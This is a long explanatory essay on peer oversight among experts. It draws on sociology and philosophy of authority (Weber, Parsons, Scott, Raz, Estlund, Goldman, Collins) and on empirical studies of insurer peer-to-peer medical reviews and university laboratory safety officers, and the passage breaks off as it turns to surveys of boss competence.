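# Oversight by technical peers: when experts accept it and when it deserves belief

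## What is peer oversight, and how does it differ from administrative control?

Peer oversight is the checking and correcting of work by people or systems with the same technical expertise as those who did it. Surgeons review other surgeons' operations, reactor operators inspect reactors run by other operators, and machine-learning researchers examine AI models built by other researchers. Administrative control is direction based on official position, rules or employment rather than knowledge of the work.

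A hospital has both administrative control and peer oversight. Its director may order a surgeon to move her Tuesday operations to Thursday, and she will probably comply even if the director has no surgical training, because allotting operating rooms is part of the director's job. A fellow surgeon may read the record of one of those operations and ask her why she operated when medication might have sufficed. He can't give her orders, but she may find his question harder to dismiss than the director's order because he knows enough to recognise a bad answer.

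In either case, oversight means examining someone's work and having some way to get it changed, which can be as weak as a remark in a corridor or as strong as the withdrawal of a licence. Authority is power combined with a claim to legitimacy, that is, to being in the right. The German sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. A robber has power in this sense, but not authority.

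Legitimacy has two senses that are easily confused. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among the people under oversight or among outsiders, that the overseer has the right to oversee. Justified legitimacy means that the overseer has that right on good grounds, whether or not anyone believes it. Hospital staff might trust an impostor with a forged diploma, for example, or mistake a careful auditor for a spy when the auditor has every right to be there. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy, but it cannot show that an overseer's right rests on good grounds. Philosophers disagree about whether superior knowledge could ever provide such grounds.

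### Authority of office and authority of knowledge

The contrast between the director and the fellow surgeon goes back to an ambiguity in Weber's account of modern administration. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber described a system in which each official has a fixed jurisdiction, higher offices supervise lower ones, and work follows general rules and written files. He also listed thorough expert training, which he thought specialised office management usually requires. In *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, Adler and Borys (1996) identify two sources of authority in Weber's account, "incumbency in a legally defined office" and control based on knowledge. In Weber's ideal case, officials have both because the organisation chooses them by examination.

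Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who brought much of Weber's work into English, thought that authority of office and technical competence often do not coincide. In a footnote to his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Parsons (1947) argued that Weber had treated two different types of structure as one. A company treasurer can sign cheques for large sums because of his office, not because he signs them more competently than the bank clerks who cash them. A physician in private practice also gives what people call orders, and most patients follow them, but she cannot coerce them and holds no office in Weber's sense. Her authority depends on the patient's consent, which depends on a belief that she has the competence to help and will use it for the patient's benefit. Her degree and licence support that belief, so her authority rests on more than personal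 impression.

The physician has expert authority, which is the ability to be followed because others think one knows the subject. The patient responds with voluntary compliance, which means following a direction without force or threat. He complies because of two beliefs, one about the doctor's knowledge and one about her motives, and he can hold one while doubting the other. He may be sure that she is competent but suspect that she recommends the operation because she gets paid for it.

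Parsons also noticed that professionals in large organisations tend to form a "company of equals", in which everyone has roughly the same formal status despite obvious differences in distinction. Universities were his best example, and he thought hospitals and law firms looked similar on close examination. People in high office usually are abler in some respect than those below them, and he called separating superiority of office from superiority of knowledge "a difficult and subtle problem". Part of the difficulty is that administration is itself a skill. Weber counted officials' knowledge of the rules as a special kind of technical learning. The hospital director may be very expert at running hospitals, but her order about the schedule is still administrative control because it does not draw on knowledge of surgery.

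This account does not fully cover peers. Parsons's patient defers to the physician because the physician knows far more, but most of that difference disappears between two surgeons. A peer reviewer by definition knows about as much as the person under review, so he cannot ask for deference on the ground that he knows more. He can offer a second look by someone who understands the work and did not do it.

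Alvin Gouldner, another American sociologist, applied the distinction to rules rather than persons. Adler and Borys report that he called Weber's bureaucracy "Janus-faced", since people in it obey partly because discipline demands it and partly because they feel a rule is the best known way to reach a goal. In his 1954 study of a gypsum plant, he found three patterns. Under representative bureaucracy, rules serve both managers and workers, as safety rules do. Under punishment-centred bureaucracy, rules give one side the right to punish the other where their interests conflict, as with a ban on taking company property home. Under mock bureaucracy, both sides ignore the rule, as they did with no-smoking signs in the 1950s. The same manager can therefore issue one rule that workers accept as sound practice and another that they experience as control.

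Gouldner attributed the pattern to the interests at stake in whatever the rule covers. Adler and Borys object that causation often runs the other way. If they are right, a rule that management designs to extract obedience can itself produce the conflict, and a colleague's check can come to feel like administrative control if it is done in the wrong way, even though the colleague's expertise has not changed.

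### Scott's three models of professional organisation

In *Managing Professional Work* (1982), the Stanford sociologist W. Richard Scott described three models of how organisations divide control between administrators and professionals, using American hospitals as his main case.

In an autonomous professional organisation, officials let the professionals as a group set goals and performance standards and make sure members keep to them. General hospitals were organisations of this type, as were law firms, elite universities and basic research institutes. A hospital's governing board was legally responsible for patients, but most boards readily let the physicians set and enforce medical standards. Administrators only supported and maintained the organisation.

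In a heteronomous organisation, professionals work within an administrative framework and under routine supervision. Scott's examples include secondary schools, libraries, engineering firms, accounting firms and hospital nursing staffs. Most of the managers are also professionals, so one person can hold both professional and administrative authority over the same subordinate. The professionals keep a good deal of discretion over technique. Scott observed that they still tend to resist outside controls on principle, objecting to the precedent even when they accept the particular rule.

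In a conjoint organisation, professionals and administrators have roughly equal power. Physicians would represent the individual patient and administrators would represent patients as a whole, for instance in a dispute over a rule that reserves a share of beds for people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for the elderly. The two sides would have permanent forums for discussing their conflicts openly. Scott presented this more as a possible model than an existing one and warned that his description might be somewhat utopian.

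He thought hospitals were drifting away from the autonomous model. Medicine had become more specialised and more expensive, and courts had begun to hold hospitals themselves responsible for the quality of care. *From the doctor's workshop to the iron cage*, a later analysis of eight US hospital-based systems, examines that shift and revises his typology into three bureaucratic modes of physician control: heteronomous, conjoint and custodial.

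The usual justification for professional autonomy, as Scott sets it out, is that complex, uncertain and important work goes best when one responsible person close to the problem has both the skill and the discretion to handle it. Long training gives that person internal standards, which colleagues reinforce. Colleagues can judge the work because they have the same skills, and they want to because the profession's reputation is also their own. Clients cannot assess the work, so they rely on the group. The economist Milton Friedman and the sociologist Eliot Freidson suggested that the causation might run the other way, with an occupation first winning a monopoly and then declaring its work too special for anyone else to judge. Scott guessed that the truth lay somewhere in between. On the more suspicious reading, peer oversight serves partly to keep outsiders out, and the professionals' own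 satisfaction with it gives patients little evidence that it works.

### Four layers of control by colleagues

Within the autonomous model, Scott distinguished four layers of peer control. In the simplest, informal control, one practitioner sees another's work, corrects it and, if necessary, imposes a sanction. The few studies available to him raised doubts about every step. Physicians may not see enough of each other's work, may be unable to judge what they do see because the field is so specialised, and may lack sanctions strong enough to back their judgements. Hospital physicians at least work close to their colleagues, unlike those in separate private practices.

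Physicians also differ in seniority, so they do not oversee one another as equals. Interns and residents treat patients under direct supervision, and their seniors control much of their income, privileges and prospects. Established physicians also decide who may join the staff and what newcomers may do, and they watch newcomers more closely during a probationary period.

The third layer consists of formal positions and committees. A hospital's medical staff has a chief of staff, department heads and standing committees, including the medical audit committees that the hospitals' accrediting body made compulsory in the 1950s. In 1961 the sociologist Mary Goss described how such a position worked in an out-patient clinic. As Scott recounts, the clinic's director, who was a physician, issued directives to the other physicians on administrative matters such as scheduling patients, and expected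 them to comply. On patient care he offered only advice. Physicians in supervisory positions routinely reviewed all case records and made suggestions to the doctor in charge of each case, and the doctors "considered it their duty to take supervisory suggestions about patient care into account".

In Goss's clinic, one person held the roles of both the hospital director and the questioning surgeon in the opening example, and his colleagues could evidently tell which role he was speaking in. Scott concluded from this case that the supervision had become formal, though still worded as advice, because the right to look at everyone's records now belonged to a few positions rather than to all colleagues. The physicians had a duty only to consider the advice, not to follow it, and could fulfill that duty by reading the note and carrying on as before. Their sense of duty also does not show whether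 patients got better care.

Two practices made formal oversight milder throughout American hospitals. Reviewers selected staff before the work began or audited records afterward, but seldom intervened during the work itself. Physicians also held supervisory posts for a short, fixed term and then returned to practice.

The fourth layer came from outside, through a federal statute that set up Professional Standards Review Organizations, some 200 local bodies that monitored the cost and quality of hospital care across whole areas. In Scott's analysis, their legitimacy came more from the statute than from the endorsement of the physicians under review. Physicians still had to fill the crucial posts, in the hope that their colleagues would accept oversight they would resist if it came from officials. These bodies could refuse to certify care for federal payment and, in rare, extreme cases, suspend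 a physician's right to payment under the public programmes. Scott called the arrangement a compromise between the profession's claim to judge itself and the government's wish to standardise. He reported a lack of interest among physicians and, in some instances, active resistance.

### Two audiences and four features

Each of these arrangements has to satisfy two groups. The experts under review decide whether to be candid with a reviewer and whether to act on what he tells them. Those who depend on the oversight, such as patients, insurers, courts and the public, cannot inspect the work themselves and need to know whether they can rely on a favourable verdict. An arrangement that the experts accept may be of no use to the second group. Scott's clearest example is the quick rotation of physicians through supervisory posts, which made the controls more acceptable to the doctors under them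 but also weaker, because the reviewers were always learning the job or preparing to leave it.

Outsiders can also be too easily satisfied. Scott noted that organisations often respond to an external requirement they think misguided by creating a new committee or office while changing their behaviour little, and outsiders who have no data on results assume the committee works. Scott's evidence that tighter structure helps patients was also modest. He quoted a review that found strong opinion and "a little evidence" that highly structured medical staffs are associated with better care, and he wanted much more research before anyone relied on that link.

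Four features of an oversight arrangement affect both audiences, sometimes in different directions. One is competence, the reviewer's ability to judge the particular work under review. A medical degree does not guarantee it, since a dermatologist would struggle to judge a cardiac surgeon's notes. But a reviewer and practitioner who are very similar can have a shared blind spot, an error both miss because they were trained alike or think alike.

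A reviewer is independent when he has nothing to gain or lose from the verdict. Independence corresponds to the second half of the belief Parsons found in patients, that the expert will use his knowledge for their good. Colleagues have a stake in their profession's reputation, which the standard justification counts as a motive to correct bad work, but which can also be a motive to hide it. Employment can compromise a reviewer too, as when a physician employed by an insurer reviews a colleague's treatment by telephone.

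Peer reviewers differ in their power to sanction. The advice of Goss's clinic director carried no penalty, while other reviews can lead to the loss of federal payment. Outsiders have reason to want reviewers to hold this power, since a reviewer who can only advise depends on the goodwill of the person he advises. But the same power can make a colleague look like an official to the people he oversees.

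The manner of oversight covers whether the reviewer gives reasons, hears the practitioner's side, and suggests or commands. Goss's director changed his manner depending on the subject, giving orders only where his colleagues already accepted that the decision belonged to his office.

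## Does knowing more give anyone the right to oversee?

Goss's clinic director gave orders about schedules but only advice about patients, and the physicians under him thought this was proper. Their opinion is evidence of perceived legitimacy. The question of justified legitimacy is whether a director with better medical judgement would have had the right to order a change of treatment. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that better judgement can sometimes give someone such a right.

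### Raz's normal justification thesis

Raz starts from the reasons a person has before anyone tells her what to do. A surgeon, for example, has reasons to spare a patient a needless operation and to operate before an infection spreads, whether or not her hospital has a rule about either. She can weigh those reasons herself, or she can treat someone else's directives as binding and try to follow them. The normal way to show that the other person has authority over her is to show that she would probably act better on her own reasons if she treated the directives as binding and tried to follow them than if she weighed the reasons herself. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.

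Himma explains in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* that two further theses go with it. The first is that a directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the person who receives it. The second is that the directive should replace some of those reasons in her deliberation, whereas ordinary advice would only add one more. *The Service Conception*, a paper on Raz's theory, also lists an independence condition, which requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding for oneself. A man might marry more happily if he let his sister choose his wife, but he still has good reason to choose for himself.

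The claim about replacement has a practical point, though it can sound servile. A surgeon who takes a colleague's advice only when she already agrees with it makes the same decisions she would have made alone. If the colleague is the better judge of some kind of case, she benefits from his judgment only by sometimes acting against her own.

Authority based on greater knowledge holds only in some cases. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that an expert's directives are useful only if the subject finds it easier to work out what they require than to assess the reasons herself. She can follow "Do not operate on this patient before Thursday" without assessing the reasons, but to follow "Operate only when the benefits justify the risks" she still has to assess them herself.

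### Why defer to an equal?

The thesis applies easily to a patient and a physician. It is harder to apply to two equally skilled surgeons, because if each judges 85% of cases correctly, neither gains by following the other. But the thesis compares results, which depend on more than knowledge, and one surgeon may be better placed than the other to judge a particular case.

A reviewer who hasn't spent a week defending a diagnosis may notice a laboratory result that the treating doctor has stopped thinking about. Once he mentions it, though, she can see it too, so advice is enough. Another reviewer may have compared 300 records of the same operation and know that her patients return to hospital unusually often. He knows more than she does, but he can simply give her the figures.

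Having no stake in the verdict is different from knowing more. A surgeon deciding whether to reopen a patient she operated on last week is also deciding whether to admit a mistake. Advising her with more information may not help, because she still has to weigh it herself, and fear of embarrassment may affect how she does that.

Expertise gives little protection against bias. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can judge specialists, reports a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, so the gap can't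 be attributed to bias alone, but it is large enough to make a sponsor's stake worth knowing.

Suppose a surgeon judges correctly in 90% of ordinary cases but in only 70% of those where her reputation is at stake, while a peer judges correctly in 85% of both. Over 100 ordinary cases, she would make 10 errors alone and 15 if she followed him. Over 100 cases that threaten her reputation, following him would cut her errors from 30 to 15. Under Raz's thesis, the peer therefore has authority only in the cases that threaten her reputation, even though his accuracy is the same in both.

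If 20 of her next 100 cases put her reputation at stake, the expected number of right decisions depends on who decides what:

| Who decides | 80 ordinary cases | 20 cases with reputation at stake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon decides all | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| The peer decides all | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| The peer decides only the 20 | 72 | 17 | 89 |

She would do slightly worse if she deferred to the peer on every case. If more than a quarter of her cases threatened her reputation, handing them all to the peer would be better than keeping them all, but dividing them would still be better than either.

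To divide them, someone has to recognise which is which, and the surgeon may be bad at that too. If she sends him only half of the 20, the total drops from 89 to 87.5. A hospital could avoid relying on her self-knowledge by using an outward sign, such as any second operation on the same patient within a month.

She may also misjudge the peer. Goldman describes how scientists rate one another by "calibration", the philosopher Philip Kitcher's term for using one's own opinions on a subject to estimate how often someone else is right. If every case is a yes-or-no question and the two surgeons' errors are unrelated, they will agree in 78% of ordinary cases but in only 64% of those where her reputation is at stake. If she judges him by her own opinions, he will therefore seem less reliable in the cases where she ought to follow him.

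### Estlund's objection

A retired surgeon who lives across the street might also judge 85% of these cases correctly, but he still can't walk onto the ward and order her to reopen a patient. In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By authority he means the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. He thinks even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund also says that knowing better cannot by itself justify coercing anyone to obey.

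Estlund had argued the point in an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought that economists should have more say in politics. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund considered the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. On that principle, whether Catholics may rule everyone else would depend on whether Catholicism is true. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion when he compared educated people with others, but Estlund argued that a reasonable citizen could still suspect some unmeasured factor of biasing the experts' judgement. He concluded that expertise can support authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise.

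In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund allowed that someone can be a legitimate boss, but explained that "because I know best" does not satisfactorily answer the question of what makes them one. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), also in Cato Unbound, that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also thought that Estlund's test of general acceptability came close to a circular defence of democracy.

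The worry about acceptability has less force in surgery than in politics. Nearly all reasonable people accept that surgical training helps someone judge whether a surgeon missed a bleeding vessel, but they may well doubt that it helps anyone decide whether a few more months of life are worth a painful operation. A surgical reviewer who rules on that second question has gone beyond his expertise.

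Consent could make an expert a legitimate overseer. A surgeon who joins a hospital staff and agrees to its rules on peer review has consented in a way that few citizens consent to their government. Estlund argues that consent under duress doesn't count and that nobody can consent without realising it, so a clause she never noticed would be a weak basis. He also argues that wrongly refusing consent doesn't always free someone from authority. If a neighbour who has helped you a great deal now needs your help cleaning his garage, you may be obliged to follow his directions even though you refused, but he has no right to force you. Estlund calls this normative consent. A surgeon who has reviewed her colleagues for years and then refuses review herself might be in a similar position.

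A fair procedure could also give someone the right to oversee. A jury's verdict binds a jailer who believes the prisoner is innocent and, within limits, binds him even if he is right. Estlund attributes this to features of the trial procedure, including its tendency to reach correct verdicts. He sees little reason for a jailer to obey a court that decided by coin toss, even though it would treat everyone equally. A hospital review committee could have similar authority over a surgeon if it appointed its members fairly, heard her side and had a reasonable record of accuracy. Its finding could then bind her even if it was mistaken.

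Finally, the right to oversee requires accountability. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. If I would do better by obeying you, I have a reason to obey, but that does not yet entitle you to demand obedience or to blame me for refusing. An overseer needs standing to hold the surgeon to account. It also seems reasonable that the overseer should answer for his own verdicts, through appeal or possible removal, since otherwise nobody could correct him if his judgement declined.

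Raz knew that many readers found his account too thin. In *The Problem of Authority*, he revisited the theory and considered whether authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent or membership in a community. His best reply is that authority, under his thesis, depends on whether this surgeon would do better by trying to follow this person's directives, not on who knows most. The retired neighbour would probably fail that test, because he lacks the patient's records and his orders would conflict with the hospital's. Being appointed helps a reviewer pass, because he gets the records and everyone knows whose directives to follow. Consent can't make up for bad judgement. If the surgeon had signed a promise to obey a reviewer who was wrong half the time, the promise would hardly oblige her to harm her patients.

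This reply explains why appointment matters in practice, but it doesn't answer Darwall's objection. If the neighbour had the records and there were no conflicting orders, the surgeon would be foolish to ignore him, but she still wouldn't owe him obedience. Raz's thesis explains when she should defer more convincingly than it explains who may require her to. The right to require deference seems to need some mixture of consent, fair appointment and accountability.

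### How a layperson can choose between experts

A patient has a more basic difficulty, because he doesn't know the figures of 90%, 70% and 85%. Suppose his surgeon says an operation was necessary and another surgeon says it wasn't. Goldman asks whether a layperson can have good grounds for trusting one expert over another, and discusses five kinds of evidence.

The patient can listen to both surgeons' arguments, but he can't check most of the premises. Goldman calls such premises "esoteric" because only people inside the field can tell whether they are true. The patient may still notice that one surgeon answers every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, which is some sign that the first has greater expertise. Quick and polished answers are a poorer sign, since someone can be coached to give them.

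He can also look at credentials and ask how many other experts agree. Credentials also depend on agreement, because the people who award them approve of those who have mastered what the awarders consider fundamental. Goldman warns that the number of experts who agree means little if they follow one another, and compares the extreme case to a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes.

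He shows this with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the operation was necessary, X the surgeon's statement that it was, and Y a reviewer's agreement. The surgeon's statement supports H to the degree that she would be likelier to make it if H were true than if H were false, which is the ratio P(X | H) / P(X | not-H). The reviewer's agreement multiplies that ratio by

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H).

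Suppose the surgeon calls an operation necessary in 80% of cases where it is and 20% of cases where it isn't. She is then four times as likely to say so when it is necessary as when it isn't. If a loyal reviewer backs her 90% of the time whether she is right or wrong, his agreement adds no evidence. If a reviewer backs her in 90% of the cases where she is right but only 30% of those where she is wrong, his agreement raises the ratio from 4 to 12. He can still start from her reasons, as long as he looks for objections she overlooked and agrees only after those objections fail.

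Evidence about interests and biases is often easier for a layperson to find, as the drug studies show. But an interest that a whole profession shares is harder to detect, because the experts a layperson would ask share it too.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000 an ordinary person couldn't check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right must have knowledge that others lack. Patients can also see whether a treatment works. A reviewer's verdicts are often harder to check, because if he says an operation was unnecessary, nobody can see what would have happened without it. Goldman admits that jurors can rarely look up the records of the experts who testify before them. But he thinks a few experts with proven records can vouch for others, including those they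 train, which gives laypeople evidence about more experts than they could check themselves.

### Being able to do the work and being able to discuss it

A reviewer may be honest and have no stake, yet never have done the work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss it competently, which people acquire by talking with practitioners for a long time. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes it as the medium of communication in scientific peer review and review committees. Committee members often judge work they couldn't do themselves.

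Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with an imitation game, adapted from Alan Turing's test for machines. An expert questions a practitioner and someone who has only interactional expertise, then tries to tell them apart from their answers. The researchers expected colour-blind people to do well at passing for people with normal colour vision, because colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colour. Collins said in an interview for Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You* that the experiment bore this out.

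Collins also tested himself. He had begun interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, during a dispute over whether the physicist Joe Weber had detected such waves. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that he answered seven questions from a specialist and fooled a panel of physicists. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) describes a later, more elaborate test, which used eight technical questions to compare him with gravitational-wave physicists, other physicists and other sociologists. His marks compared well with those of the gravitational-wave physicists and were markedly better than the other groups'. He also marked the answers, and his marking was much closer to the specialists' than the other groups' was.

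The marking matters more than the answers for oversight, because a reviewer has to judge other people's work. But this is one man after four decades in one field, and a written test with set questions doesn't show that he could find an unsuspected error in a new experiment. Conversation alone also probably wouldn't teach a reviewer to judge how a surgeon handles a needle.

How much skill an overseer needs therefore depends on what he is allowed to do and in which cases. To give useful advice, he may need only enough to ask good questions, because the surgeon can reject a bad suggestion. To overrule her, he must judge better than she does in the cases where he can overrule her. In the invented example, a reviewer who is right 75% of the time would meet that standard in cases where her reputation is at stake, and interactional expertise might be enough to reach that accuracy if the decision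 depends on records and reasons. In ordinary cases he would have to be right more than 90% of the time, which a reviewer as skilled as the surgeon will seldom manage from the file alone, without having examined the patient.

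## Why do experts accept one reviewer and resist another?

Doctors who work for US health insurers often overrule a patient's own doctor without having examined the patient. Insurers refuse to pay for many drugs and operations unless the patient's doctor gets their approval first, a requirement called prior authorization. When an insurer refuses, the doctor often has to argue the case by telephone with one of the insurer's physicians, in a call usually known as a peer-to-peer review. Few of the doctors who make these calls think they are talking to a peer, even though both people have medical degrees.

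### Peers in name

In December 2025 the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,000 practising US physicians. Of those who took part in peer-to-peer reviews, only 16% said the insurer's "peer" often or always had the appropriate qualifications. The figure was also 16% in the AMA's survey a year earlier, when most of the others answered "sometimes" or "rarely". In June 2025 about 60 insurers had pledged that a licensed and qualified clinician would review every refusal based on medical necessity. Medical Economics (2026) reported that this was the only part of the pledge that took effect immediately, yet 24% of the physicians thought insurers were keeping it.

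The AMA campaigns against prior authorization in its present form, so it has an interest in these results, and it published them in a press release criticising the insurers. The physicians have an interest too, because the reviewers can refuse treatments they have ordered. For the earlier survey, the AMA drew its sample from an online panel and kept only physicians who deal with prior authorizations in a typical week, which excluded doctors who rarely meet these reviewers. The 16% also reflects physicians' opinions, not a check of the reviewers' licences.

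The answers also depend on how the AMA (2026) defined a qualified peer in its question list: someone with a licence in the doctor's own state and the same specialty as physicians who typically manage the condition. A rheumatologist who has to justify a lupus drug to a retired obstetrician would answer "no", and would have good reason to doubt his competence. But she would also have to answer "no" about an excellent rheumatologist licensed in the wrong state. The AMA did not ask whether she distrusted the reviewer because the insurer paid him, or whether he had listened to her, so the survey can't show how doctors would receive a well-matched specialist on the insurer's payroll.

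Recordings of such calls show that both sides work to keep them friendly. Boyd (1998), in *Bureaucratic authority in the "company of equals"*, analysed audio recordings of telephone reviews and concentrated on three recurring moments: the reviewer's first request for information about the patient, the doctor's description immediately afterwards, and the reviewer's announcement of his decision.

Each of these moments can sound like a consultation or an interrogation. A reviewer might begin by asking the doctor to tell him about the child, or by asking why the child needs an operation at all. The doctor can present the case as she would to a colleague, or she can defend herself. The announcement is the hardest moment to keep collegial because it shows that the reviewer has the power to refuse. Boyd found that doctors and reviewers both responded to the tension between collegial and bureaucratic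 pressures in ways that could soften the challenge to their relationship. This preserved the ideal of professional autonomy even where the review itself compromised it.

The doctor's reasons for being polite are less obvious than the reviewer's, since her request may be denied. She may simply want the approval and see no advantage in arguing. Courtesy also lets her treat the call as a conversation between colleagues, which is easier to accept than asking an insurance company for permission. Her politeness is therefore poor evidence that she thinks the reviewer has any right to decide.

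In a companion study of what reviewers decided, *Adherence to prescribed explicit criteria during utilization review*, Kleinman, Boyd and Heritage (1997) examined transcripts of 96 telephone reviews from 1990 and 1991. In each case a doctor wanted to insert tubes in the eardrums of a patient under 16, and an initial screen had classed the operation as inappropriate. The reviewers were California physicians working for a review firm that had given them explicit criteria. They recommended surgery in 78% of the cases (about 75), but the criteria or special circumstances supported only 29% of those recommendations, leaving about 53 without support. The reviewers never refused an operation that the criteria supported.

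Most of these doctors got what they asked for, so they had little reason to resent the outcome. Anyone who relied on the firm to apply its criteria had more reason to object. Neither study measured how the doctors felt about the calls, so the studies can't show whether leniency led doctors to accept the reviewers. The AMA's figures can't show this either, because they come from more than thirty years later and cover every kind of treatment.

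### Two groups of safety officers

Unlike a colleague, an insurer's reviewer works for a different employer, may have a different specialty, isn't there when the work is done, and can block payment. To find out which difference matters, one would want to compare overseers who are alike in most respects and oversee the same people. Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, found something close to this at a large US research university she calls Eastern.

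Two groups of safety officers worked there. Health physicists oversaw radioisotopes, the radioactive materials that researchers use as tracers, and biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological material. Both groups oversaw 71 of the same laboratories, which used both kinds of material. Huising shadowed the officers five days a week for four months, then several days a month for the next 22 months. She also did 61 interviews and took notes on 95 informal conversations.

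On paper, the two groups were hard to tell apart. Both had a legal mandate and helped laboratories apply for the internal licences they needed, and the head of each chaired the university committee that approved the applications. Every officer had at least a bachelor's degree, most had a master's and a few had doctorates. All held or were working towards an accreditation that requires at least six years of responsible experience.

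The health physicists started in 1949 by doing every job connected with radiation, and continued to as the number of laboratories grew past 100. They collected waste, delivered containers, calibrated Geiger counters and wiped floors and sinks to test for contamination. These jobs took them into each laboratory two or three times a month, usually without warning. The biosafety officers, who started in 1977, kept the work that required scientific and legal knowledge. They read research protocols and journal articles, dealt mainly with the professors in charge, and left waste and spills to contractors, other departments and the laboratories. Most researchers saw them only at an annual inspection or training session. Huising traces the difference between the two groups to the preferences of their founders.

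Both arrangements ran for decades without recorded problems. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected the university and found no major violations, but nobody could explain to the inspectors how the university kept its laboratories compliant. Eastern agreed to create a management system, and its new managers wanted the officers to write down what they knew so that departments could take over much of the oversight. Both groups kept working as before without objecting openly. The managers gained influence through researchers' complaints.

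Huising counted 13 complaints about the biosafety officers' rules and advice, and 11 of them reached managers. None of the seven complaints about the health physicists left the laboratory. Some complaints about the two groups were nearly identical. For example, researchers complained to both that licences took weeks, and both settled that complaint locally.

Health physicists and biosafety officers both told researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, so this rule offers the clearest comparison between them. Researchers hated it because they were constantly carrying things in and out, and one calculated that her laboratory would have to close its doors about 40 times a day. When a health physicist found a door open, he let the researchers protest and said, "I know, I know, but it's the rule." Over the next two days he put his head round the door and waved. The biosafety officers reprimanded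 laboratories at the annual inspection and didn't know how unpopular the rule was. Researchers took their objections to the new department coordinators, who asked which regulation required closed doors. The biosafety officers admitted that none did and that the rule rested on their own professional judgement. The university dropped their rule and replaced the signs, but no one asked whether a regulation required the health physicists' version.

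The biosafety officers lost more because of other complaints. Managers made them write standard procedures, which allowed departments to oversee biological waste and laboratory moves themselves. Managers also took the disposal of contaminated needles and broken glass away from the officers and offered it to the health physicists, who accepted in return for more staff and money. The health physicists kept control of all their existing work.

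Huising attributes the officers' success to what she calls relational authority, the capacity to get people to comply voluntarily with commands. The officers built it by doing favours, correcting mistakes privately and on the spot, and listening to complaints. One favour was lending their own laboratory to a professor whose space was under renovation. Researchers believed the officers' sympathy because they had watched them struggle with the same closed doors while pushing carts. Huising calls the menial part of this "scut work", a term from hospitals, and argues that professionals who delegate it lose a source of authority.

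She doubts that expertise explains the difference. Unlike the patients Parsons described, the researchers hadn't chosen their safety officers, and keeping a door closed solved a problem for the university but added to the researchers' own. The biosafety officers relied on their scientific knowledge and wanted researchers to see them as peers, but the researchers did not. The health physicists didn't expect to be seen that way. One professor introduced an officer to his laboratory as someone "here to tell you about some bullshit".

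### What one university can show

Huising's comparison makes it unlikely that credentials alone produce compliance. But equal credentials don't mean equal competence at the task. A graduate student once asked a biosafety officer where to put a needle contaminated with both blood and radioisotopes. The officer gave the wrong answer, even after several clarifying questions, because she didn't know that laboratories often produce such mixed waste. The health physicists had learned how laboratories ran by spending time in them, much as Collins learned gravitational-wave physics from the physicists. They may have won compliance partly because their advice was better. Huising reasonably treats this local knowledge as one of the benefits of presence, but this means her study can't separate the effect of presence from the effect of competence.

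The missing complaints are also hard to interpret. A health physicist once found a contaminated needle in ordinary rubbish. He listened to the researcher's excuses, told her to fish out the needles herself and arranged new training for the whole laboratory within the week. Managers never heard about it. That may well be the best way to get needles into the right container, but it means outsiders cannot tell a laboratory with one mistake from one with 20. An officer who depends on a professor's goodwill also has something to lose by reporting him, so the favours that led researchers to accept oversight may have made it less independent.

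Huising's evidence concerns who complained, to whom, and who lost control of their work. It does not show that the laboratories handled radioisotopes more safely than biological material. She reports that the two ways of working had produced no difference in recorded failures or accidents before the reform. The difference between them had consequences only because the new system gave researchers someone to complain to and gave managers a reason to listen.

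The study covers many laboratories but only two groups of officers, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. The biosafety officers had about twice as many laboratories across the university as the radiation officers. A Geiger counter finds most radioactive spills, and radioactive material decays, whereas biological material multiplies and some of its dangers are unknown. Huising argues that these differences don't explain the pattern, partly because similar groups at other universities divide their work differently. That variation supports her claim that the officers had a choice, but she doesn't compare complaints at those universities.

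Researchers also ranked above both groups in the university's hierarchy. Huising says it is unclear what overseers would need to do if they had the same standing as the people they oversee. Neither group did the researchers' kind of work, so a fellow biologist might not need to change air filters to get researchers to listen to her. She would still have to know what happened in the laboratory, and Scott doubted that even hospital physicians saw enough of each other's work.

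### Bosses who know the job

Competence plays a larger part in surveys of ordinary employees. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) compared workers' opinions of their supervisors' abilities with the workers' own job satisfaction, using British and American data and several measures of competence.

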